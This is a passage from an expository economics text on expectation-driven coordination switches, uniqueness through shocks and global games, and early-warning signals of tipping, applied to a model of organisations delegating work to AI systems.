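All these models assume that people already share the right expectations. In Krugman's economy, every worker has to know which of many possible paths the others expect. Krugman acknowledged that there may be no particular reason to believe in the future move that everyone is waiting for. He wanted to assume that the group takes the shortest route to its destination, but found nothing in the economics that requires it. The theory therefore shows which switches are possible, but not how likely they are.

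Experience may even weaken the necessary belief. In the economy that stands still at 40%, workers have to believe that a general move has an 8.3% chance of starting each year. If 30 years pass without one, which happens about 8% of the time, workers who learn from this history will probably lower their estimate. The wage gap then outweighs the prospect of a move, and they begin to leave the second sector. Where everyone starts in the first sector, growing doubt has no visible effect, but it makes people less likely to respond when the speech or symbolic date arrives.

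Someone may align people's expectations deliberately. In his 1943 "Big Push" theory, Paul Rosenstein-Rodan gave this task to development policy. Firms in a poor country may invest only if they expect other firms to invest, so the government has to get them all to expect high investment. But an announcement works only if each firm thinks the others believe it, so it may fail if the government has a record of abandoning its plans. Other theorists instead added shocks or private information to the model, and found that this can leave only one outcome for people to expect.

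## When shocks or private information leave only one outcome

The self-fulfilling switches in Krugman's economy and in the shared model depend on the simplifying assumptions that everyone knows the fundamentals exactly and expects them to stay constant. If fundamentals fluctuate, or if people observe them with small private errors, people can often work out what others will do, and there may be only one outcome they can expect.

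### Fundamentals that fluctuate

*Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) starts from a simplified version of Matsuyama's model of industrialisation. This version has two sectors like those in Krugman's economy, but workers can change sector only at random moments, as in the shared model. It also has an overlap when fundamentals are constant.

They then let the fundamentals follow a *Brownian motion*, the continuous-time version of a random walk. They also assumed *dominance regions*, extreme values of the fundamentals at which one sector is the better choice whatever other workers do.

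They illustrate the result with the price of oil. Suppose manufacturing uses so much energy that cottage production is certain to be the better choice once oil costs $1,000 a barrel. If the price were fixed at $999, everyone could stay in manufacturing forever. But if the price fluctuates, it may well pass $1,000 before a worker gets another chance to move, and others would then leave manufacturing. A worker choosing at $999 therefore picks cottage production. Since everyone can work this out, the same reasoning applies at $998, then $997, and so on.

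A similar chain starts from very cheap oil and makes manufacturing the only sensible choice at higher and higher oil prices. The first chain might stop at $50 and the second at $10. Between these prices, workers choose cottage production if that sector is already large enough, and manufacturing otherwise. The outcome in this range still depends on the sector's starting size, but only one set of beliefs is possible for each starting size.

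### The elimination step by step

The shared model is the special case of this one in which every organisation has the same cost of 1. If β = 1, δ = 1, θ = 0.1 and z fluctuates without a trend, an organisation does better by delegating whenever z is above 1 − 0.524x. This holds even in the worst case for that organisation, where everyone who reviews their choice later keeps the task with people. Every organisation therefore delegates when the point (x, z) is to the right of the line z = 1 − 0.524x on a plot of z against x.

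If an organisation is slightly to the left of the line, z will probably spend some time on the right before that organisation's next review, and organisations reviewed during that time will delegate. This rules out the worst case, so delegating is already worthwhile a little to the left of the line. This gives a new line, and the same argument applies to it. The lines converge to a limit, and if everyone follows the limiting line, no organisation gains by doing anything else.

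To show that no other equilibrium exists, Frankel and Pauzner placed a copy of the limiting line so far to the left that not delegating is certain to be best there. They moved the copy to the right by the same kind of elimination until it could go no further. An organisation must then be indifferent between delegating and not delegating at some point on the copy.

Another organisation, facing the same share x on the original line, is also indifferent. Because the two lines have the same shape, both organisations expect the same changes in z and in the share from then on. If the lines were apart, the organisation on the original line would have a higher z at every future date and would gain more from delegating. They could not then both be indifferent, so the lines must coincide.

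For any path of z, the share can therefore follow only one path, and sunspots have no effect. This is true for shocks of any size, so adding even tiny shocks to a model with constant fundamentals can reduce many possible outcomes to one.

### Thresholds in the shared model

When shocks are very small, Frankel and Pauzner can calculate the dividing line. An organisation on the line is indifferent if its advantage from delegating, averaged over all possible shares l between 0 and 1, is zero. The weights in this average are (l/x)^(θ/δ) for shares below the current share x, and ((1 − l)/(1 − x))^(θ/δ) for shares above it. With an advantage of z + l − 1, the line is

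Z(x) = (δ + θ − θx)/(2δ + θ).

If nobody delegates yet, organisations start to delegate when z reaches (δ + θ)/(2δ + θ). If everyone delegates, they start to stop delegating when z falls to δ/(2δ + θ). The following illustrative values are calculated from these formulas for θ = 0.1.

| Revision rate δ | Average time between reviews | Switch up at z | Switch back at z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months | 0.506 | 0.494 |
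| 1 | 1 year | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| any, if organisations look only at the present | – | 1 | 0 |

At δ = 1, the upper threshold is 0.524, the same value at which expectations could first lift the share from zero under constant fundamentals. With small shocks, organisations must switch as soon as a self-fulfilling switch is possible.

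This follows from how the share leaves the dividing line. To the right of the line it rises at speed δ(1 − x), and to the left it falls at speed δx. Frankel and Pauzner show that, with very small shocks, the share leaves the line almost immediately and heads for one end, going up with probability 1 − x and down with probability x. When nobody delegates (x = 0), the share can't fall, so an organisation on the line can count on others to start delegating.

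The range of z in which history matters has a width of θ/(2δ + θ), which shrinks as organisations become more patient or revise more often. For an organisation on the line, a higher current share raises the share it will see on the way to either end, but also makes a rise from there less likely. Without discounting, these effects cancel exactly, and organisations switch in both directions at z = 0.5. Discounting gives more weight to the near future, when the share is still close to its current value, so the current share matters more. Faster revision shortens the move to either end, so discounting has less effect.

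At δ = 0.05, an organisation is committed for 20 years on average and discounts heavily over that time. History then matters across half of the range between 0 and 1. At z = 0.6, for example, the share rises if it is above 30% and falls if it is below.

The formula assumes that z changes slowly compared with the share. If everyone expects z to rise steadily by 0.05 a year, organisations take part of that rise into account in advance. They then switch up at about 0.48 instead of 0.524 when δ = 1, and at about 0.42 instead of 0.75 when δ = 0.05.

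### What uniqueness through shocks requires

The elimination needs a starting point at both high and low z. In the shared model, z must be able to rise high enough that delegating is worthwhile for an organisation that does it alone, and fall low enough that delegating isn't worthwhile even if every other organisation does it. Frankel and Pauzner point to models in which shocks can't make any choice dominant and multiple equilibria survive. Having only one of the two regions isn't enough. If organisations never had reason to stop delegating while all the others continued, we could not rule out that a fully delegated economy stays that way whatever the value of z.

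The shocks also have to be persistent, so that organisations can use the present z to help predict z in the near future. This requirement is mild when shocks are small, because even a z that tends strongly to return to its average is persistent enough.

Finally, shocks must come frequently. Suppose z typically changes by 0.02 over a year, and therefore by about 0.001 over a day. In one day the share moves by less than 0.3 percentage points, which at δ = 1 changes its distance from the line by less than 0.0002, so a random change in z can easily carry an organisation across the line before the share has moved away. If z changed only when a developer released a new AI system, the share could move far from the line between releases, and the next release might change z too little to bring it back. Z can jump occasionally as long as it also fluctuates continuously, for example because prices change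 every day.

The argument also assumes a lot about how people reason. With changes of 0.02 in a typical year, z would need more than 500 years to wander from 0.524 to 1. Yet organisations switch at 0.524 only because of a chain of reasoning that starts from what they would do above 1. Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge that people must make complicated calculations, trust others to make them too, and agree on fine details such as the structure of the shocks. Their theorem therefore explains how expectations could come to agree only for people who already share the same model. They also leave open what shocks would do in Krugman's version, where people can move at any time but pay more if many others move too.

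### Small private errors

If everyone has to choose at the same moment, fundamentals have no time to change between choices, so uniqueness needs a different argument. In a *global game*, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that, in such games with two players and two options, step-by-step elimination leaves both players with only the risk-dominant option as the errors shrink to zero.

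Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, applied the idea to a large number of speculators. They noted that the European Exchange Rate Mechanism had been vulnerable to attack for at least two years before its crisis, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. Theories of self-fulfilling attacks could explain why an attack was possible then, but not its timing.

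In a simple version of such a game, the strength of a currency peg is a number k, the share of speculators who must attack to break it. Attacking costs each speculator 0.4 and earns 1 if the peg falls. A peg with k below 0 falls by itself, and one with k above 1 survives any attack. If k lies between 0 and 1 and everyone knows its value, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone attacks and one in which nobody does.

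Now suppose that each speculator sees k with a small private error and has no other information. Speculators with low signals attack and those with high signals don't, so someone in between is indifferent. She doesn't know how her signal ranks among the others, and every rank is equally likely, so to her every share of attackers from 0 to 1 is equally likely too. The chance that the share reaches k is therefore 1 − k. An attack is just worth its cost if this chance is 0.4, so the peg falls if k is below 0.6 and survives if it is above.

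By the same reasoning, an indifferent organisation in the shared model with identical costs would expect an average share of 50%, so organisations would switch at z = 0.5. Frankel and Pauzner's formula gives the same value when organisations revise very quickly. Delegating also becomes risk-dominant at this value, so this is where rare, independent mistakes would start to favour it in the long run. Because these approaches agree, 0.5 is a natural benchmark for patient organisations or very fast revision, although they all assume identical organisations that respond to the overall share.

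Tiny errors in signals matter so much because they prevent *common knowledge* that the peg can survive. Common knowledge would require everyone to know it, everyone to know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a peg cannot survive if its strength is below 0.20, and signals are off by at most 0.01. A speculator with a signal of 0.26 knows that the peg can survive, but other speculators may have signals as low as 0.24. They also know that it can survive, but they have to allow for others with signals of 0.22. Speculators with signals of 0.22 know it too, but they have to allow for others at 0.20, who can't be sure. Morris and Shin infer that a "grain of doubt" about what others believe can start a crisis even if everyone knows that the economy is sound.

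A single threshold also makes it possible to study the effects of policy. If the cost of an attack rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the peg survives at any strength above 0.5, instead of only above 0.6. If k were common knowledge, both equilibria would still exist at every strength between 0 and 1 after the same increase.

Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, found that the outcome in this model remains unique even if speculators can observe sunspots. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended Carlsson and van Damme's result to any number of players and actions, but found that which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the errors. In such games, an analyst could know that there is only one outcome and still be unable to predict it.

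### Public information

The indifferent speculator considered every rank equally likely because her own signal was her only information. If everyone also sees an official statistic, she can use it to guess what the others will do. A speculator may then attack after a bad figure, even if her own signal is reassuring, because she knows that everyone else has seen the figure too.

Let n be the standard deviation of the errors in private signals, and m that of the error in the public one. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices* (2006), restate the condition for uniqueness that Morris and Shin derived for this case. In the game above, the outcome is unique for every value of the public signal if and only if

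n ≤ √(2π) · m² ≈ 2.5 · m².

Economists often write this condition in terms of *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance. The precision of the public signal divided by the square root of the precision of the private signals must be no more than about 2.5.

Because m enters as a square, better public information makes uniqueness much harder. The private error can be at most 0.10 when the public error is 0.2, and at most 0.025 when the public error is 0.1. In both cases, the private signal must be more accurate than the public one.

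This complicates Morris and Shin's advice that authorities should respond to a crisis with prominent public announcements. They suggest that the $40 billion rescue package for Mexico worked more because of its publicity than its size, but they don't test this. In their own model, common knowledge that the peg can survive makes two outcomes possible, an attack or no attack. An announcement could therefore prevent an attack, but speculators could also use it to coordinate one.

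Angeletos and Werning mainly object that public information is rarely independent of private information. In their model, people first trade an asset whose value depends on the strength of the peg, then decide whether to attack. The asset's price reflects what traders know, but random changes in supply add noise. The price's error as a signal of k is m = K · n², where K is larger if traders are more risk-averse or the supply is more erratic.

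For example, if K is 5 and the private error is 0.3, the price has an error of 0.45 and there is only one outcome. If people become better informed and the private error falls to 0.2, they trade more aggressively on what they know, and the error in the price falls from 0.45 to 0.2. A single outcome would now require a private error of at most 0.10, so there are several outcomes. If the error in the price had stayed at 0.45, the same improvement in private information would have made uniqueness more secure.

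This effect doesn't require markets. Angeletos and Werning consider a talk show on which N randomly chosen people reveal their signals to everyone. If the private error is n, the public error is n/√N, and the outcome is unique only if n is at least about 0.4 · N. Even one guest restores multiple outcomes if private errors are below about 0.4. A noisy public report on how many people are attacking has a similar effect, which matters for bank runs because they get wide news coverage.

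Angeletos and Werning concede that the result depends on how information gets into prices. If the asset's value also depends on something unrelated to the peg, that limits how accurate the price can become. Very precise private information then leads to a unique outcome again, unless the asset's value depends on the attack itself.

Public information is much less of a problem for Frankel and Pauzner's argument, because everyone in their model sees the fundamentals and the sizes of both sectors perfectly. The outcome is unique because fundamentals change while people are locked into their choices. An accurate public index of AI capability and adoption could therefore make several outcomes possible again if organisations all had to decide on the same day, but not if they reviewed their choices at different times and the theorem's other conditions held.

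### Learning from a failed attack

Speculators can usually attack a peg more than once. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) lets them attack in every period until the peg falls, with new private information each time. The model assumes that the strength of the peg never changes, and that private information is always precise enough that the outcome would be unique if speculators had only one chance to attack.

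In the first period there is only one outcome. Some speculators attack, and the peg falls if it is weaker than a certain threshold. If it survives, everyone knows that it is stronger than that. From then on, no speculator has reason to attack without expecting others to, so the elimination loses one of its starting points. There is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again.

A second attack may become possible as new private information arrives, because speculators then rely less on what they learned from the failed attack. If they were initially confident in the peg, many equilibria eventually exist, differing in the number and dates of attacks. Angeletos and colleagues describe quiet phases, in which no attack can happen, followed by phases of distress, in which a change of mood could start one at any time. A large failed attack makes speculators more confident in the peg than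 a small one does, so they need more new information before they can attack again.

Fundamentals still limit which pegs can fall. In the example with an attack cost of 0.4, once private information is very precise, later attacks can break pegs with a strength of up to about 0.6, but not much stronger ones. The strength of a peg may therefore determine whether it eventually falls, while expectations determine when.

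If the strength of the peg also changes in ways that nobody observes, surviving an attack is weaker evidence that the peg is strong. There may then be only one outcome in periods when private information is precise enough. But if these changes are small, the equilibria remain close to those of the model without them. So small shocks to fundamentals leave only one equilibrium in Frankel and Pauzner's model but not in this one, where nobody observes the fundamentals exactly and everyone can choose again in each period. Whether a group has one possible outcome or several may depend on details like these, which are hard to observe from outside.

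### Sudden shifts with only one outcome

A unique outcome can still change abruptly. Suppose the private errors in the currency example have a standard deviation of 0.01 and there is no public signal. About 99% of speculators attack a peg with a strength of 0.58, while only 4% attack one with a strength of 0.62. A slight weakening can therefore bring down a peg that looked safe shortly before. Frankel and Burdzy reach a similar conclusion in *Shocks and Business Cycles* about a model in which economists had attributed booms and recessions to sunspots. Adding shocks to payoffs gives the model a unique equilibrium, but the economy can still move between booms and recessions without any large shock.

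A unique outcome can depend on more than fundamentals. Angeletos and Werning show that more precise private information can make whether the peg survives more sensitive to noise, even when there is only one equilibrium. The noise in their model comes from random changes in the asset's supply, which also affect its price and therefore the decision to attack.

In the shared model with identical costs and δ = 1, let z start at 0.4 and rise by 0.01 a year, with small fluctuations around the trend. Forward-looking organisations wait about 12 years, then each starts to delegate at its next review. The share delegating passes 60% within a year and 95% within about three. Organisations that responded only to the present would wait 60 years. Foresight also makes the change easier to reverse. If z later fell, forward-looking organisations would start to go back at around 0.48, but those that responded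 only to the present would keep delegating until z reached 0.

Expectations still cause this switch. At z = 0.524, an organisation that delegated alone would lose 0.476 a year, so it delegates only because it expects the others to follow. But organisations can no longer choose between expectations, so the switch happens at about the same z every time. With constant fundamentals, a sunspot could have triggered it anywhere between 0.524 and 1.

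## Whether looking ahead removes the slowing down, and where such switches belong

In Krugman's economy, a general move can begin even though the economy still recovers from small disturbances as it did before. Foresight seems the obvious reason, since people who look ahead need not wait for the old state to weaken. *Early warning signals (2013)*, a review of the ecological literature, argues that researchers must distinguish the systems in which a warning should appear from those that can shift without one. The shared model can be used to test whether foresight makes this difference. Its organisations either respond only to the present or look ahead, and their costs are either identical or different, which gives four cases.

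The figures below are illustrations calculated from the shared model with β = 1, δ = 1 per year and θ = 0.1 per year. Where costs differ, their spread is s = 0.16.

### Identical costs

Let every organisation have a cost of 1, and let almost nobody delegate. As long as delegating does not pay, every organisation that comes up for review keeps its task with people or takes it back. Each year a fraction δ of the delegating organisations come up for review, so

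dx/dt = −δx.

If an accident lifts the share from 0 to 2%, the excess fades at the rate δ whether or not organisations look ahead. Present-minded organisations take their tasks back at the review because delegating is not worthwhile today, and forward-looking ones do the same because it will not be worthwhile over the period of their commitment.

The equation holds until the switch begins. The switch begins at z = 1 for present-minded organisations and may begin as early as z = 0.524 for forward-looking ones. Until then, κ stays at δ for both.

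Foresight therefore can't explain the missing warning, because there is none when organisations consider only the present either. The warning is missing because identical costs produce a step in F. Until conditions reach a certain point, one more organisation delegating leads no others to delegate, and at that point it leads all the rest to do so.

Foresight changes the conditions under which the group can switch. Frankel and Pauzner show that, with constant fundamentals, the range in which several outcomes are possible grows as people become more patient relative to how quickly they can move. This range vanishes in the limit of complete myopia. When organisations discount at 0.1 per year, expectations can lift the share from zero only if z is above 0.524. At 3 per year, z must be above 0.8. The rate of recovery from small disturbances is δ in both cases.

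### Different costs

When costs differ, foresight does affect recovery. The quantity A is the benefit of delegating that an organisation expects on average over its commitment, with later years discounted. Differentiating its definition gives a second equation alongside the law of motion for the share:

dx/dt = δ[F(A) − x]

dA/dt = (δ + θ)(A − z − βx).

The second equation is a consistency condition, like the one for q in Krugman's economy, not a description of people slowly adjusting their beliefs. The expected benefit can exceed today's benefit only if benefits are going to rise.

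Now let the share be a small distance y from its stable value, and let everyone expect this gap to fade at the rate κ. After u years the gap will be y · exp(−κu). Averaged over an organisation's commitment, the extra benefit from delegating is

βy · (δ + θ)/(δ + θ + κ).

A present-minded organisation would count the whole of βy. A forward-looking one counts less because it expects part of the extra delegation to have disappeared before its next review. Putting the smaller figure into the law of motion gives

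κ = δ · [1 − βF′ · (δ + θ)/(δ + θ + κ)].

Multiplying out leads to κ² + θκ − δ(δ + θ)(1 − βF′) = 0, and the positive solution is

κ = [√(θ² + 4δ(δ + θ)(1 − βF′)) − θ]/2.

If θ is very large, this becomes the present-minded formula, δ(1 − βF′). It is zero at the fold, where βF′ = 1. Foresight does not move the steady states, so the fold stays where it was.

| Share that delegates | κ, present-minded | κ, forward-looking | Yearly autocorrelation, forward-looking |
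|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 15% | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 19% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| 20% (fold) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

So the recovery rate still falls to zero before the state disappears, but it falls later. Forward-looking organisations treat a chance rise in the share as temporary, which makes it fade sooner. Close to the fold, a disturbance outlasts most commitments, so organisations have little reason to discount it and foresight no longer speeds recovery.

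For very patient organisations, κ is approximately δ · √(1 − βF′). The term under the root falls with the square root of the remaining distance d to the fold, so κ falls with the fourth root of d. κ therefore halves only when d has shrunk to a sixteenth of its initial value, compared with a quarter for present-minded organisations.

Foresight weakens an already weak signal. As the share goes from 5% to 10%, the yearly autocorrelation of forward-looking organisations rises by only 0.08, less than half the standard error of an estimate from twenty yearly readings (about 0.19). *Network resilience (2020)*, a review of how networks withstand disturbances, describes Arriving early enough for people to avoid the transition as a fundamental criterion for a warning. The slowing is less likely to meet that criterion when organisations look ahead.

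The size of the effect depends on how often organisations review their choices. If they do so every 20 years on average, κ is 0.27δ at a share of 15%, not far above the 0.20δ for present-minded organisations. They behave almost like present-minded organisations because discounting over such a long commitment gives the distant future little weight.

The derivation assumes that everyone expects the gap to fade. The quadratic equation has a second solution, which describes gaps that grow, at a rate of about 0.93 per year when the share is 5%. In a plot of x and A, the low state is therefore a *saddle*: paths approach it along one line and move away from it in every other direction. The share returns to 5% after a disturbance because organisations hold the expectations that lie on this line. The recovery rate of a forward-looking group describes what happens while its members expect recovery,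 and it can't be used to predict whether they will continue to expect it.

### Leaving before the fold

A group can leave the low state early if some other path, starting from the same share, ends at the high state. Without discounting we can find out when such a path exists. For θ = 0, the two equations keep the quantity

G(A) − xA + zx + βx²/2

constant along every path, where G(A) is the area under F up to A. This resembles the conservation of energy in a pendulum without friction. A path that ends at the high state must have that state's value all along, and it can start from the low share only if the low state's value is no larger. By symmetry, the two values are equal at z = 0.5. Above 0.5 the high state's value is larger, so expectations can carry the group up.

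With θ = 0.1 the quantity changes slowly along the path, which moves the limit to about z = 0.513. The overlap does extend down to the low state, which the roots at the threshold left open, but only from that value onwards. At this point about 7% of organisations delegate, κ is 0.77 per year, and yearly autocorrelation is 0.46. If z has risen from 0, it has covered 89% of the distance to the fold, but almost all of the slowing is still to come.

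At z = 0.548, 10% of organisations delegate, and this share can persist indefinitely. If organisations come to expect a general move to delegation, the benefit they expect from delegating over their next commitment jumps from 0.65 to about 0.91. Then 36% of those that come up for review choose to delegate, instead of 10%. The share passes 50% after about 15 months, which confirms the expectation, although z has not changed and is still some way from the fold. Present-minded organisations took 18 years to reach 50% even after z had passed the fold, because each increase in the share had to happen before it could attract more of them.

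The slowing can thus correctly indicate the distance to the fold and still mislead an observer about the time left before a switch. The group may never reach the conditions in the later rows of the table, because it can switch while its recovery is still fast.

If everyone can see that z will rise, Krugman's backward reasoning about currency pegs can also rule out a late switch. Suppose identical organisations planned to start delegating only when a slowly rising z reached 0.7. An organisation reviewing its choice shortly before then would expect a benefit of about 1.18 from delegating, against a cost of 1, so it would delegate at once. The same reasoning would make the start earlier and earlier, until z was only about 0.524 and an organisation no longer gained by moving before the others.

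Because costs differ, some organisations are always close to indifferent, so a change in expectations has some effect on the share that delegates. In Krugman's economy, where workers are identical, expectations can change without any visible effect. If, at z = 0.548, organisations come to see a 5% chance each year that a general move will begin, those closest to delegating do so in advance, and the share rises from 10% to about 12%. An analyst who saw this rise could not distinguish it from the effect of a small improvement in AI systems.

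### Anticipation in other models

Researchers who study people and their environment have added anticipation to tipping models, usually in a simpler form. In *Anticipation-induced social tipping*, Müller, Heitzig and colleagues (2020) describe a network of people who either pollute or do not. Pollution drifts towards a level set by the share of polluters. People forecast pollution by extending its current trend linearly over a period called the anticipation time.

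In the main example, a polluter tends to stop if the pollution forecast is above 0.6 and fewer than 40% of their contacts pollute. A non-polluter tends to start if the forecast is below 0.6 and at least 40% of their contacts pollute. People also respond to current pollution, but much more weakly. If pollution never changes, a population can end up with everyone or nobody polluting. Once pollution responds to behaviour, only one long-run outcome remains, with both pollution and the share of polluters at 0.6.

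But a population can take very long to get there. If the anticipation time is at least about 20 times the average lifetime of pollution, some populations have few polluters for a long time. The share of polluters rises slowly to 40%, then suddenly jumps above 60% before settling back to 60%. The length of the first phase follows from the equations. People react whenever the forecast strays from 0.6, which keeps the forecast close to that value. Pollution can therefore rise only at a rate of about its remaining distance to 0.6 divided by the anticipation time. With an anticipation time of 100 lifetimes, pollution takes about 40 lifetimes to rise from 0.3 to just below 0.4.

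Müller and colleagues note that no bifurcation occurs here and conclude that social tipping can be more than a fold caused by a changing parameter. The model supports this conclusion, but it does not show that foresight takes a system outside the standard theory. A straight-line forecast is a fixed function of the present state, so in the large-population version the present still determines the future. Several futures are possible in Krugman's economy because people there consider what others will choose next, which the people in this model never do.

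During the long quiet phase, the population drifts slowly towards a threshold rather than recovering to a stable state, so the useful measurement would be how far the share of polluters is from 40%.

Human responses can weaken a warning even if nobody forecasts anything. Bauch, Sigdel and colleagues (2016), in *Early warning signals of regime shifts in coupled human–environment systems*, compared a model of a forest alone with one that also included people's opinions on conservation, using data from old-growth forests in Oregon. Adding people made the forest's warning signals fainter and also ambiguous, since they could precede either an era of conservation or the collapse of both the forest and the conservation movement.

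In some cases the forest stayed permanently close to collapse, because people grew complacent when it seemed safe and responded quickly when it was in danger. An observer would correctly find low resilience year after year, but could not use this to predict when a collapse would happen.

In *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models*, Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand (2024) attribute the weaker signals to people valuing a resource more as it becomes scarce. This pushes the resource back towards its normal level and so reduces its fluctuations. Foresight in the shared model has a similar effect, because a disturbance fades faster when organisations expect it to fade.

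Farahbakhsh and colleagues found only a few studies that compared signals from the human and the environmental side of the same model. In those studies, only the human data, such as the fraction of people who favour conservation or the profits of those who harvest the resource, gave reliable warnings. They suggest that the variable closest to the cause of the change may show the clearest signal. In a lake where researchers added predators, for example, the species that interacted directly with the predators gave earlier warnings than species further removed. For the shared model, this is a reason to measure the delegated share itself rather than something that depends on it. But if expectations start the switch, the variable closest to the cause is A, which jumps instead of slowly losing stability.

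People may also act on the warning signals themselves. According to the Becker Friedman Institute (2016), the economist William Brock, co-author of the logistic model of choice behind the curve F, was sceptical in an October 2016 lecture that the warning signs found in ecosystems could exist in asset markets. He argued that traders would act on any such signal and it would be "traded away". He acknowledged exceptions but expected such signals to be brief.

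This restates the efficient-markets hypothesis, and it is persuasive for prices. If rising variance reliably preceded crashes, investors would sell when they saw it, and the price would fall then instead of later. The argument applies less well to a quantity like the share of organisations that delegate. In the shared model, the share of forward-looking organisations returns to its stable value at a predictable speed, and no one forgoes a profit by letting it. Organisations also cannot act on the signal immediately, because they have to wait for their next review. If they did notice the slowing and concluded that a general move to delegation was near, they would delegate sooner, which would bring the switch forward, perhaps before anyone else had time to use the warning.

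### Noise, a threshold or a class of its own

How we should classify an expectation-driven switch depends partly on what we count as the state of the system. One proposal is to include people's beliefs in the state and treat events such as speeches and symbolic dates as noise acting on them. The switch is then a case of noise-induced tipping. This works well for Krugman's move on a random date, because the wait for it is memoryless, like the wait for an escape over a barrier, and so the two can't be told apart from waiting times alone.

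But the noise description leaves out why the event has any effect. A sunspot's effect depends on whether people expect one another to follow it, so it has no strength of the kind Kramers' formula requires. A noise model can summarise how often switches have happened, but we could not calculate that frequency from the size of the disturbances.

Another proposal is to treat the switch as crossing a threshold in fundamentals, which is right if small shocks or private information leave only one outcome. With identical organisations, the share then falls when z is on one side of the dividing line and rises when it is on the other. This law of motion is fixed, even though forward-looking people generate it. When z rises from 0.50 to 0.52, the share above which organisations delegate drops from 50% to 8%, and at 0.524 it reaches zero. The low state then meets the threshold and disappears, as in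 bifurcation tipping. Recovery does not slow, however, because the law of motion changes abruptly at the line rather than smoothly.

On this view, expectations only help to determine where the threshold lies. An analyst who knew θ, δ and β could, in principle, predict the switch from z. But the threshold depends on beliefs that can change, such as those about how fast z will rise. An analyst may also be unable to check whether the conditions for a single outcome hold.

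The remaining option is to give these switches a class of their own, on the grounds that people's expectations determine a path that no fixed law generates. Ashwin and colleagues' three types of tipping all assume such a law, f. Without any disturbance, a share of 10% can either stay where it is or start to rise at z = 0.548 in the shared model with different costs, and no single function f can produce both outcomes.

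A sceptic could reply that "selection" only names what the theory does not explain. On this view, once we identify what coordinates people, it will be either a random event or a threshold, and one of the other two descriptions will apply. This criticism is fair if the aim is only to describe when switches happen, but less convincing if the aim is to know what could stop one.

If identical organisations at z = 0.548 respond only to the present and a disturbance pushes the share that delegates past the 45% threshold, the share keeps rising unless another disturbance pushes it back. If they look ahead and z is constant, the share can reach 80% and still fall back without any disturbance, because the expectation that nobody will delegate is self-fulfilling from any share below 86%. Whether the share is above or below 45% therefore no longer determines which way it goes.

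A separate class therefore seems justified, but only where more than one path is possible. If only one is possible, the switch belongs with bifurcation tipping, even if it looks like a wave of changed opinion.

Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Social tipping processes for sustainability*, draw on a workshop of 25 experts from the climate and social sciences to argue, on broader grounds, that social tipping is categorically different from other kinds. Their main reason is that people have agency, including foresight and the ability to plan. They also point to the structure of social networks, the shorter timescales, and the many causes involved, which can rarely be reduced to a single control parameter comparable to global temperature. People can also create new feedbacks that slow or redirect a change after it passes a tipping point.

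The four cases suggest that agency is too broad a criterion. Present-minded organisations in the shared model also choose deliberately, yet they still tip at an ordinary fold. The relevant criterion is whether people's forecasts of one another allow several paths.

Under Winkelmann and colleagues' definition, a social system also has low stability near its critical condition, which is true of a fold. An expectation-driven switch meets the definition only if low stability can mean that a change of belief could move the group. If low stability has its ordinary meaning of slow recovery, the state at z = 0.513 is still fairly stable.

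Such categories are hard to apply to a real case, as their main example shows. In autumn 2018 about 5% of Germans named the environment as an important problem, and a year later 40–60% did. The rise seems to have coincided with the large *FridaysForFuture* protests of March, May and September 2019. Growing concern might have brought public opinion to a fold, the protests might have acted as shocks, or people might have spoken up because they expected others to do so. Poll results over time would look much the same in all three cases.

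| Type of transition | Trigger | Recovery of the share beforehand | What moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation tipping at a smooth fold | slow change in z removes the present state | slows to zero, later if people look ahead | z, and the share drifts after it |
| Noise-induced tipping | random disturbances to the share | no trend if z and the noise stay the same | the share, which climbs to the threshold |
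| Rate-induced tipping | z changes faster than the system can follow | slows, sometimes only during the rush | z, followed by a growing lag |
| Shock-induced tipping | one large disturbance | no trend | the share, in a single jump |
| Threshold with identical, forward-looking actors | z crosses the dividing line | stays at δ | z |
| Expectation-driven switching | people come to expect one another to move | can be fast; slow only if a fold is also near | expectations, then choices at reviews, then the share |

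*Shock-induced tipping* is perhaps the type of tipping closest to expectation-driven switching. Chekroun and Lucarini define it as a single finite disturbance that sends a system from one basin of attraction into another. A shock can do this even if the system is far from a fold and recovering quickly, and its earlier fluctuations need not show a trend. A surprise announcement that starts a general move to another equilibrium looks similar in all these respects.

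The two differ in what the event has to change. At z = 0.548 in the model with different costs, a shock to present-minded organisations has to lift the share from 10% to any level above the threshold of 36%. An announcement to forward-looking organisations leaves the share at 10% at first and raises the benefit that they expect. This expectation has to match the change that it brings about. If it jumped to 0.8 instead of 0.91, no future course of the share from 10% to either stable state would fulfil it, unless organisations also expected further random events.

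Shocks and expectations can also work together. With identical costs and z = 0.4, nobody delegates, and expectations alone cannot start a move towards delegation. If a shock raised the share delegating to 25%, it would fall back to zero among present-minded organisations, because their threshold is 60%. Forward-looking organisations could continue to full delegation, because this becomes self-fulfilling from a share of about 24%. Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that many social tipping points involve both a gradual change in conditions and a shock. In this example, the gradual rise in z determines how large the shock must be, and expectations determine whether delegation then spreads or falls back to zero.

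## Experiments and records that tell the mechanisms apart

Outside the laboratory, payoffs and expectations usually change together, so it is hard to tell which caused a switch. For example, Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2011), in the working version of *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, cite several historical studies in which bank runs coincided with worsening economic conditions, and one that concludes runs are often coordination failures. In an experiment, researchers can hold payoffs fixed, so if a group still switches, a change in payoffs cannot be the cause.

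### Signals that change no payoff

There was no direct evidence for the theory of sunspots until Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, set up markets in which a meaningless public signal could determine which equilibrium traders reached. They compared a closed-book call market, where traders submit bids and offers without seeing anyone else's, with a double auction, where traders can watch bids and offers come in. The signal always determined the outcome in the call market, but only occasionally in the double auction.

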